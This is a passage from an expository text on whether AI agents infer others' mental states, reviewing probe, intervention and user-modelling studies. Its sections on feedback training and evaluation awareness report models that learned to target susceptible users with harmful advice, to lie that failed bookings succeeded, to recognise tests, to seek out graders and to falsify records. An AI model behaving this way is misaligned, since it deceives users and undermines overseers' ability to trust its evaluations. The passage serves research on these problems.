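Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, looked for emotion in the internal activity of seven models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 families. They assembled about 400,000 short messages, each labelled as neutral or with one of six emotions, and trained small probe networks to recover the labels. In models that had only learned to predict text, the probes were right 69% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

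Zhang and Zhong conclude that further training on example conversations sharpened this information, but accuracy improved in all seven models only when the researchers put each message into the model's chat format, so the input changed as well as the model. When the probes worked from the same text before and after training, accuracy rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in the four Qwen models and fell by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the three LLaMA models. An emergency-call agent built on such a model would probably have information about fearful wording before it received any reward.

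A language model assigned the emotion labels, and a language model also wrote or rewrote over three quarters of the messages labelled as fearful. The probes therefore detect emotion that another model would find in the wording, which can differ from what the caller feels. They provide no evidence about callers who are terrified but sound composed.

Models also infer a user's identity. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or social position at the start. The researchers trained linear probes on these introductions and applied them as the conversations went on. When users had stated nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics shifted the probes' predictions in all three models tested.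 Even when a user had introduced himself as a man, the probes could classify him as a woman after he discussed clothing design.

Nobody had trained these models to guess users' gender for a reward, but all three had received general training as assistants, so the experiment doesn't isolate what they learned from predicting text. The mistake about the man resembles a cue rule, because a stereotyped hobby outweighed direct evidence. Reinforcement on a task where such mistakes lowered the reward might correct them, but it would then be improving an existing inference rather than creating one.

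Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, studied something closer to inference about a particular person. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of the language model Claude, with no training for poker, played 100 hands against each other. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Their notes began with labels such as "aggressive player" and progressed to predictions about what an opponent would do in a given situation. In some notes, the agents even considered what an opponent thought of them. The agents without notes scored zero for theory of mind in all ten of their sessions.

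That perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models scored the agents by reading notes that the instructions forbade the other agents to write. Of the notes' 56 descriptions of an opponent's play, 55% were right about how that opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who differed more. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to find.

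So a language model can write plausible theories about other players without any reinforcement on the task. Finding such theories after reinforcement would therefore reveal little about what the model had learned from the reward. Their accuracy would be more informative, because a model that acts on a wrong theory about an opponent loses chips even if the theory is plausible.

### Learning which users to mislead

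If callers rate the emergency-call agent, training can reward it for learning what pleases them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, in four kinds of simulated conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or drinking. In another, users asked an assistant to book something, but the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see this. The other two involved advice about whether to try something harmful, and questions about politics.

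Each round of training began with conversations between the current model and simulated users. Another language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the model to favour the highly rated kind of reply over the poorly rated kind, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

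The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds when all the simulated users rewarded them. The therapy chatbot encouraged people's addictions, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking lie works only because the user has a false belief about what the tool did. But no user in that setting could see the tool, so the assistant could learn to lie every time without tracking what any user knew. A test of whether it tracks beliefs would need some users who could see the error message.

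For the best-known result, the researchers divided the therapy chatbot's users into a susceptible group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and everyone else, who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving appropriately with the rest.

The way the researchers chose training examples may help explain how so few users could have this effect. In most runs, they sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round. About three of these would involve a susceptible user, but only ten would count as thumbs-up, so a single delighted user could supply a tenth of the approved examples.

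Before each conversation, the model received notes on the user's history and character, so it didn't have to infer who was susceptible. The notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. One man's notes, for example, described him as someone who followed suggestions without questioning them. The other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions. The original model could presumably interpret these descriptions, so this result is mainly evidence that training on ratings taught the model to act on them.

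Williams and colleagues recognised that the notes might make targeting too easy, and ran further experiments in which half of the users were susceptible.

| Available sign of susceptibility | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear wording in the user's message, with no notes | The model learned to target faster than with the original notes |
| Subtle wording in the message, with no notes | It struggled after one message but had no trouble with two exchanges |
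| Only the user's reactions during the conversation | It was harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| A favourite colour mentioned in the notes | It learned to target faster than with notes on gullibility |

The favourite colour is the clearest example of a cue rule. The researchers made susceptible users like red and the others like blue. They invented this link, so the model can't have learned it from human text. The model didn't need a concept of gullibility to use the link. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have slowed learning, because the original model was especially careful with such people.

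The experiment that relied on users' reactions is the best evidence of inference. Both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. But it might have followed a simple rule, such as giving more encouragement to anyone who had welcomed it the first time. Its accuracy was also far lower than the result with 2% of users might suggest. If the model had been equally accurate when only 2% of users were susceptible, 93% of its harmful conversations would have been with other users.

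If the text had contained a weaker sign of which users were susceptible, the model probably wouldn't have kept misleading so many of them. Williams and colleagues note that when the model is unsure about a user, the expected reward for a harmful reply depends on how common susceptible users are. The emergency-call agent's threshold for sending an ambulance followed from the same reasoning. When few users are susceptible, the model needs stronger evidence that a user is one of them before a harmful reply is worth the risk of a bad rating. The model therefore needed a strong sign in the text to target a 2% minority precisely.

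Later, the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its reply. A trained model's written account of what a user needs is therefore weak evidence of what it has inferred.

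Standard safety tests mostly failed to reveal the change. The trained models' scores for toxicity and for agreeing with users too readily often stayed about the same, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped more, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about the result.

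All the users and ratings were artificial, and the researchers accept that some of the situations were unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a few real users rewarded bad advice. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers.

### Finding out what a user needs

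Training an assistant on a score for the finished task could better encourage it to ask questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to help simulated users write documents and code and solve maths problems. Another language model played the user, with a goal that the assistant couldn't see.

A clarifying question contains no answer, so it earns nothing if the task score depends only on the current reply. The researchers therefore simulated several ways the conversation might continue after each reply and averaged the resulting scores. They scored a conversation $t$ with a user whose goal was $g$ as

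$$R^*(t\mid g)\approx S(\text{final answer},y_g)-\min[\lambda\,\text{tokens}(t),1]+R_{\text{judge}}(t)$$

Here $S$ compares the final answer with a reference solution $y_g$. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the severity of the penalty. Tokens are the units of text that language models process. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another language model's rating of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

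Only $S$ scores the finished task. The judge might reward questions for making the conversation more interactive, even if the answers were useless, so CollabLLM isn't trained on task reward alone. Wu and colleagues found that rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, including one that scored only the task. But they didn't test a reward that accounted for later turns and scored only the task, so the comparison can't show whether asking questions arises from task reward.

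They also compared the trained model with the original model instructed to ask questions. The last column of this table shows results for the model trained by online DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

| Task and measure | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, percentage passing tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
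| Maths, percentage correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The instruction alone gave the original model about 60% of the improvement from training for documents, nearly half for code and just over a quarter for maths. Training produced the rest, perhaps by improving when the assistant asked questions. Wu and colleagues observed that the instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary ones.

Training on the coding task made the model much more likely to ask for clarification on unfamiliar questions, and somewhat better at recognizing when clarification was needed. It asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of unambiguous ones, up from 10%. Its average accuracy across the two types rose from 53% to 63%. A model that always asked, or never did, would score 50%.

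In one study, 201 people each worked on a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants liked questions that made them think of something new, though some complained of having to repeat information. These results show that people found the questions useful, but not that the assistant had worked out what each person wanted.

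Suh and colleagues found that simulated users were more useful in training when they were based on real conversations. Their reward was tied more closely to the user's intent, because the judging models were given that intent and the assistant wasn't. The assistant didn't have to state the intent, so working it out could raise the reward only by improving its replies. However, the judges scored the quality of the replies, so a clearer style could also raise the reward.

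The improvements varied by task in a way that suggests training affected more than style. Suh and colleagues used a benchmark of real requests to compare assistants trained with the realistic simulator and assistants trained with a role-played user. Those trained with the realistic simulator satisfied more of the listed requirements in creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points, and in editing, by 10.2. The two groups didn't differ significantly in maths or coding, where the request usually determines the right answer. The researchers attribute this pattern to the need to accommodate a user's goals in open-ended work. Using a larger model for the realistic simulator helped, but using a larger model to role-play users didn't.

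Yet the intents came from a language model's summaries of what users had said in real conversations. A summary can include something the user revealed only at the end, but not a need that the user never mentioned or didn't know about. If the man with the gallstone, who suggested he might be constipated, had been in the training data, his recorded intent might have been "find out what to do about constipation", and an agent would have earned full marks for helping with that.

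None of these experiments tests whether an agent comes to recognise a caller's distress when its reward depends only on the outcome. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, Wu and colleagues also rewarded interaction, and Suh and colleagues rewarded a judgement of the replies. For a direct test, experimenters could give each simulated caller a medical condition and an independently chosen way of describing it, and reward the agent only for the caller's medical outcome. They could then vary distress among callers with the same condition, and compare the agent with a copy from before training.

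### Working out what a task is for

A model can also make inferences about the people who set its tasks. Suppose supervisors sometimes place test calls to the emergency-call agent. If the agent can recognise these calls, it may handle them differently from real ones, which would mislead the supervisors about how it treats real callers.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported results from part of the training of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The share of samples with remarks about being evaluated, in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) explains that these percentages come from an early and a late copy of the model in a single training run.

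A follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, published by OpenAI in March 2026, clarifies that the measure counts how often the model remarks that it is in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. It did not include alignment tests, so the model's reward can't have come from recognising them. On capability tests, the number of such remarks stayed at zero throughout.

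A broader kind of reasoning did increase on both types of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call it metagaming, meaning reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, beyond what the task describes. They suspect it helps earn reward in general. For example, a programming task might have hidden tests, and a model that considers what they check may do better. On an unfamiliar alignment test, the same habit could lead the model to conclude that someone is testing its behaviour, even if training never rewarded that particular conclusion.

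Metagaming rose even on a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level would prevent its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. That reasoning didn't increase when they said instead that scoring below that level would prevent deployment. This fits the earlier argument about the value of information. In the second version, doing well is the best choice whether the model's goal is to answer correctly or to be deployed, so thinking about the evaluation has little effect on its choice.

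A reply in the online discussion of the follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, suggests a similar rule of thumb, which is to imagine a model that has seen only capability tasks scored by outcome and ask when thinking about oversight would have helped it.

The pattern also appears in models other than o3. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model with the same training data. The later version had about three more weeks of reinforcement on problems whose answers a program could check, and it remarked on evaluation roughly twice as often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also reports that metagaming rose across a series of copies saved during reinforcement training.

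A model might become more inclined to mention what it could already detect, so more remarks don't necessarily mean better recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran something close to the before-and-after comparison that the emergency-call example requires. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, which has copies available from successive stages of training. The base copy has only learned to predict text. The next has also learned from example answers, the third from preferences between answers, and the last has been trained further for reasoning.

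The researchers built a probe by averaging the difference in the model's internal activity across 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the probe could separate real users' messages from questions in an honesty test. It separated them to some extent even in the base copy. Separation improved after the model was trained on example answers and changed little after that.

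In the larger model, the share of replies that showed signs of evaluation awareness was 0.9% for the base copy, then 3.4%, 3.8% and 6.1% after successive stages of training. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern for evaluation, these signs became more common, and the effect grew with each stage. The later stages therefore seem to have done more to connect the distinction with what the model writes than to create or sharpen it. This is closest to the last row of the table of invented figures, in which reinforcement teaches a model to act on something it can already recognise.

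Honesty questions differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences. The probe also evidently measures something different from counts of the model's remarks about being evaluated. For individual prompts, the probe's score was almost unrelated to whether the model made such a remark. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most models it was no higher than for random directions in the internal activity.

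It is also unclear how much of this reasoning concerns people. Hobbhahn describes the late copy of the model searching its files for the program that would grade it, which requires no theory about anyone's mind. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines the increase and reports that whether the model was being tested and whether the scenario was real did not seem especially important in its reasoning, although the researchers at first thought it was trying to find out. During training, the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. It may be estimating a scoring rule rather than the purpose of whoever wrote the rule.

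These remarks can affect behaviour, whatever they represent. Hobbhahn reports that a model took more covert actions when researchers removed remarks about evaluation from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. The effect was only partial, perhaps because removing the words doesn't remove everything that led the model to write them.

The same difficulty arises when remarks disappear during training. In a test where o3 could falsify records, metagaming, or thinking about who might be checking, appeared in 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training but only 2.7% in the released model. Falsification and other misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing those thoughts down.

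## What a network's internal activity can show

If a probe can predict from the emergency-call agent's memory which callers are in danger, then danger is decodable, meaning that the memory carries information about it. This does not show whether the network computed the information or copied it from an obvious sign in the call. It also does not show whether the policy uses the information, that is, whether the agent would act differently if its memory indicated something else.

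The cue rule shows why each claim needs its own test. Suppose the agent remembers a single number, which is 1 if it has heard broken speech and 0 otherwise, and dispatches an ambulance when the number is 1. With the original figures, this number accounts for 43% of the variance in whether callers are in danger, so danger can be decoded from it. The policy also uses the number, since the agent would dispatch if an experimenter changed it from 0 to 1. But the network has computed nothing about danger, because the broken speech itself accounts for the same 43%. Conversely, an agent might work out that a caller is afraid and never act on it.

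### What a probe can learn by itself

Because a probe is trained, some of its accuracy may come from its own learning and not from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones, to measure how much the probe can learn on its own.

In the emergency-call example, experimenters could toss a coin for each of fifty recorded callers to decide whether to label all of that caller's calls "distressed" or "calm", then train a second probe to predict these random labels as a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the distress probe were right 80% of the time with the real labels and 75% with the random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 percentage points, and most of its accuracy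 might come from recognising individual callers.

A control task would also help with the cooking agents, because the probes used on them could have succeeded by recognising individual partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared those probes with probes trained on random data, which can't identify a partner. A control task that assigned each partner a random speed would show how much the probes gained from recognising partners.

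Low selectivity is hard to interpret, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe got 74% of random labels for words right, only about 20 points below its accuracy on their real parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, which contradicted the study's other results. A probe can easily learn whatever label the experimenters attached to a word if the network's activity identifies that word, whereas the usual interpretation assumes that the activity can't help with random labels.

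Experimenters can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left those probes able to exploit position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Similarly, if experimenters suspected that the distress probe was only detecting how long a call had lasted, they could shuffle its labels among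 calls of the same length and train a control probe on them.

The network's structure may also make a quantity decodable without any training, as it partly did in the odour experiment by Hennig and colleagues. Experimenters can check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. They should give the untrained copy recordings of the trained agent's calls, because an untrained agent would ask questions at random and so get different answers.

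Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows what training added, but not whether the trained network has inferred anything, since training might only have taught it to retain an obvious cue.

### Floors and ceilings

A network can't contain more information about a caller than it has received. To say that it computed a caller's distress therefore has to mean that its activity predicts distress better than some simple description of the call does. Garg (2026), in the preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a measure:

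$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the best score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from everything the network received. The gap between them is the headroom, so $U$ is the share of it that the probe recovers. The scores are usually $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains.

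Suppose experimenters have ratings of each caller's distress, and a probe on the agent's memory predicts them with a score of 0.60. The full recordings would allow a score of 0.80. If the words alone give 0.55, then

$$U=\frac{0.60-0.55}{0.80-0.55}=0.2$$

and the probe score provides little evidence that the network combined the words with tone and timing. If the words alone give 0.10, $U$ is $0.50/0.70$, or about 0.71, and the same probe score is good evidence that the network did more than register the words.

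Garg shows that the headroom can disappear in two ways. The floor would rise to the ceiling if no caller ever played down their distress, because the words would then reveal nearly all of it. A bad line that hid everything except the words would instead lower the ceiling to the floor. In either case, even a high-scoring probe could not show that the network had inferred anything beyond the words.

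In the board game Othello, an opponent's discs change colour when a player traps them, so a network given only a list of moves has to compute who owns each square. Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict legal moves from such lists. Garg calculated a baseline that used who had placed each disc and ignored colour changes, and it was right for 80% of squares. A linear probe that used the network's activity to classify squares as black, white or empty was right for only 74%. Adding the network's activity to the baseline's inputs didn't improve predictions, so this probe provides no evidence that the network tracked the colour changes.

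When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe was right 99% of the time, against a floor of 81%, and recovered 92% of the headroom. The network had computed the changes of colour, but it represented the board from the point of view of the player to move. A poor result can therefore mean that the experimenters probed for the wrong quantity. An emergency-call agent's memory might similarly record how much worse a caller is than she admits, rather than how distressed she is.

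The ceiling matters most when experimenters compare agents that have received different evidence. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, some of which disagreed more than others, and probed them for a statistic that an ideal analyst would use. On new data that contained less information about how much the studies really disagreed, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the networks used the weaker evidence equally well. The drop in the probe score alone would have suggested that they had stopped computing the statistic properly.

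The same check would suit the cooking agent that couldn't control its partner's job. That agent may have had weaker evidence about the partner's speed than the agent with the button. Calculating a separate ceiling for each agent, based on what it had observed, would help show whether the agent's memory or its evidence explains the poorer probe results.

Experimenters still have to decide what counts as a simple input. For the cooking agents, the floor could be based on only the latest view of the kitchen. Any memory of the partner's pace would then count as computation. The floor could also include a count of how often the partner had acted, but then an agent that only counted would score close to zero even though it had learned what it needed to know. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe scores and reporting results for several choices where no single one is obvious.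 Experimenters will also overestimate $U$ if they underestimate either the floor or the ceiling.

### Reading a user's age from a conversation

Garg applied the floor to a well-known claim that a language model forms an internal model of its user. Chen and colleagues (2024) had based this claim on linear probes that successfully predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B. One set of probes used the activity after a prompt asking about the user. Another set, intended for steering the model's replies, used the activity at the end of the user's message.

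As a baseline, Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model. Its accuracy was close to that of the published probes.

| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
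| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All the probes that followed a question about the user scored within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and the others all scored slightly below it. The classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when it was given only the user's side of the conversation.

The explanation is that Chen and colleagues generated the conversations by having language models play users with assigned attributes, and the models wrote those attributes into what the users said. Part of the signal also came from the writing style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

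Garg concludes only that the published scores can't establish whether the model has a user model. The floors are so high that probes have almost no room to score above them. A proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. The floor also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probes detect.

The same difficulty would affect a distress probe for the emergency-call agent if its developers had asked a language model to write calls from distressed people. The callers in these written calls would probably say they were frightened. Distressed callers who don't say so matter most here, so the experimenters would need recordings in which distressed and calm callers used similar words.

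### How an intervention works

A probe only observes a network's activity, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently without the information the probe finds. To test whether an agent uses the information found by a linear probe for danger, for example, experimenters can change the activity and see what the agent does.

1. They take the probe's weights as a direction $w$ in the agent's memory. Moving the memory along this direction raises the probe's estimate of danger.
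2. They write down what should happen if the agent uses that estimate. In a call about mild indigestion, the agent should become more likely to dispatch an ambulance or ring back later. It should still understand the caller's address.
3. They replay the call and, at a chosen moment, replace the memory $M$ with $M+\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit.
4. They let the agent continue and compare its actions with those in the unedited call.
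5. They repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length, because any large disturbance may change what an agent does.

Experimenters can also intervene without using a direction, either by transplanting the agent's whole memory from another call or by disabling part of the network. A transplant also brings along everything else the agent remembered from that call. If the agent stops sending ambulances to callers in danger after part of the network is disabled, that part was needed, but it may have been needed for understanding speech rather than for estimating danger.

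Editing a network's internal activity and seeing the predicted change in behavior doesn't show whether the agent infers a mental state or follows a cue rule, because an agent that remembers only that a person's speech was broken would respond to the edit just as well. The case for inference is strongest when the activity also carries more information about the mental state than a demanding baseline, and a single edit changes several decisions in the expected ways.

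### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in the internal activity of an agent trained without a simulator to plan with. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player on an eight-by-eight board pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Each of the three layers in the agent's recurrent network keeps its memory in a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square.

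Linear probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode and from which direction. Others predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions often formed connected routes that led the boxes to the targets. Probes that received only the board did far worse, so the agent's memory contained information that a linear probe couldn't get directly from the board.

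Another experiment supports the claim that the network computed these plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each episode, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved. The board didn't change during those steps, so the improvement must have come from the network's own processing.

Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a short and a long solution. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activity at the squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction of travel at the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In one set of 200 puzzles, the routes were for the agent itself, and in another they were for a box.

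| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe's directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Step 5 is necessary because even random directions put the agent on the long route about 30% of the time, though their success varied enormously. Without that comparison, the 56% for boxes in the first layer would look more impressive than it is. The evidence from the later layers is much stronger. In the researchers' examples, the edited agent's decoded plan also switched to the long route.

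These results provide good evidence for all three claims, but only about the agent's own plans. Activity that predicts the agent's next moves is probably close to what selects them. A caller's distress is less directly tied to any particular action, and experimenters can't use a square on a board to decide where to edit the network's activity, as they can with planned moves.

### A partner's goal that the agent seemed to ignore

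In an informal 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao tried to extend this method to two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and head for goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but has to infer the other's goal from how the other moves, and both lose points if they collide at the entrance to a corridor. The agents use a modified version of the Sokoban agent's network.

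A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would choose. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions for a corridor that were right with the share of actual cases it found, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. But when Cao added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's memory, the probabilities of the agent's next actions changed only slightly. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, by a factor of 1.35.

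The probe's F1 score of 0.903 shows that the partner's goal could be decoded from the network's activity. But Cao reports no baseline from the raw observations or an untrained network, and on such a small board the partner may already be at the entrance to its corridor by the fifth step. If the partner's visible position alone gave an F1 of 0.85, most of the 0.903 could be explained without any inference.

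Cao's preferred explanation for the failed edit is that the probe found the wrong direction. Suppose two numbers in the memory both rise when the partner is heading right. The probe may rely mainly on the number that is less noisy, while the policy uses only the other. Changing the first would then convince the probe and have no effect on the agent. For a policy that reads its memory linearly along a direction $u$, an edit changes its preference for an action by

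$$\alpha\,u\cdot w=\alpha\,|u|\,|w|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The last stage of Cao's network reads 2,016 numbers. In a space that large, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the edit would have about a fiftieth of the effect of a well-aimed one. Cao also suggests that the agent may have spread the information across many weakly related numbers. A transplant of the whole memory from an episode with a different partner goal would avoid both problems.

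The task itself may also explain the result. Each agent has an assigned goal, so it has to reach the same corridor wherever its partner goes. Knowing the partner's goal mainly helps it avoid a collision at an entrance, perhaps by waiting a step. An agent that fully accepted the inserted belief might therefore barely change its route. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, edited plans that determined the route.

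The agent could also see its partner throughout. If Cao edited the memory only once, the partner's next few moves would have given the agent new evidence of the partner's real goal, and the agent may have corrected itself. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every step.

Finally, a single network controlled both agents. Cao warns that this might make a partner's goal decodable for reasons unrelated to inference from what the agent observes. Shared parameters don't reveal the partner's goal in a particular episode, and the probe started at chance. But they make the partner behave exactly as the agent would with the same goal, so the agent could predict the partner using what it has learned about pursuing its own goals. This resembles Premack and Woodruff's empathy view. Sharing a network could also have interfered with the edit. If one direction represented "the goal is on the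 right" regardless of whose goal it was, adding it might have drawn the agent towards a corridor it should have left free.

Cao then tested an Overcooked agent whose memory was a flat list of 64 numbers. Adding a probe's direction for a dish to this memory lowered the team's score by 20 points. It was unclear whether the edit had changed the agent's representation of the dish or only disrupted its play.

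### Editing what a network represents about others

The nearest success with agents trained by reward comes from *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* by Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), a study mainly about mice. The researchers recorded neurons in pairs of interacting mice and looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two brains. They then trained two artificial agents, an explorer rewarded for visiting new tiles and a chaser rewarded for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had a limited view and a recurrent network of 256 units. The agents shared no parameters, which avoids one of the problems in Cao's experiment.

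As the agents learned to interact, their networks also developed shared patterns of activity. When the researchers disrupted the components that contributed to these patterns, the agents' social actions fell substantially. This is evidence that the agents used the disrupted activity to interact, but it doesn't show what the activity represented. Two networks may show similar patterns because both are responding to the same near-collision. A chaser that could no longer register the explorer's position would also chase it less, whether or not it had represented the explorer's intentions.

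Researchers have intervened more precisely in language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) in which two models of about 7 billion parameters read stories about characters with false beliefs. Linear probes distinguished what a character believed from what the reader knew, and pushing the models' activity along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. According to the survey, later work found that representations of other people's beliefs changed with prompt details that shouldn't matter, while representations of what the reader knew were fairly stable.

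In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used causal tests to work out how a language model answers questions about what a character in a story believes. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They found that the model uses internal identifiers to look up information from earlier in the story. It first retrieves the identifier of the state that the character associates with the object, then the word for that state. If one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookup to add the observed character's action to the observer's beliefs. Unlike a probe score, this account specifies which information the model retrieves and when.

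However, these models had already learned from human writing, and the characters exist only in a story. The results show that networks can represent other people's beliefs in a form that experimenters can edit, but they do not show that task reward produces such representations.

Specific beliefs are easier to edit in a model that represents them explicitly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where a person is going, with a separate entry for whether that person believes each of 24 places is open. Changing the entry for the person's actual goal to "closed" reliably lowered the predicted probability of that goal, but only by about 0.02 when the model had seen a quarter of the journey. The effect was even smaller halfway through, when the person's movements had provided more evidence. Cao's lack of effect after several steps is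 less surprising given that the effect of an edit shrinks even in a model designed to be edited.

In none of these studies did researchers edit what an agent trained only on task reward had inferred about its partner, then check for the specific change in behaviour that the edit should cause. The cooking agent of Mon-Williams and colleagues would be a good subject, because it has a button whose best use depends on how fast the partner does each job. Experimenters could take an episode with a partner that is quick with onions and slow at serving, and replace the agent's memory with one from an episode where the partner had the opposite strengths. If the agent uses what it remembers about its partner, it should assign the partner to serving, then change the assignment as the soup fails to arrive. To rule out that the agent is only continuing the other episode's job assignments, the experimenters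 could choose two episodes in which the partner was doing the same job when they copied the memory.

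## What behaviour can show

A hospital that bought an emergency-call agent might be able to observe only what callers said and what the agent did, not the network's internal activity. Psychologists who study animals usually face the same limit, and they have long disagreed about whether behaviour alone can show that an animal attributes mental states to others.

### The logical problem

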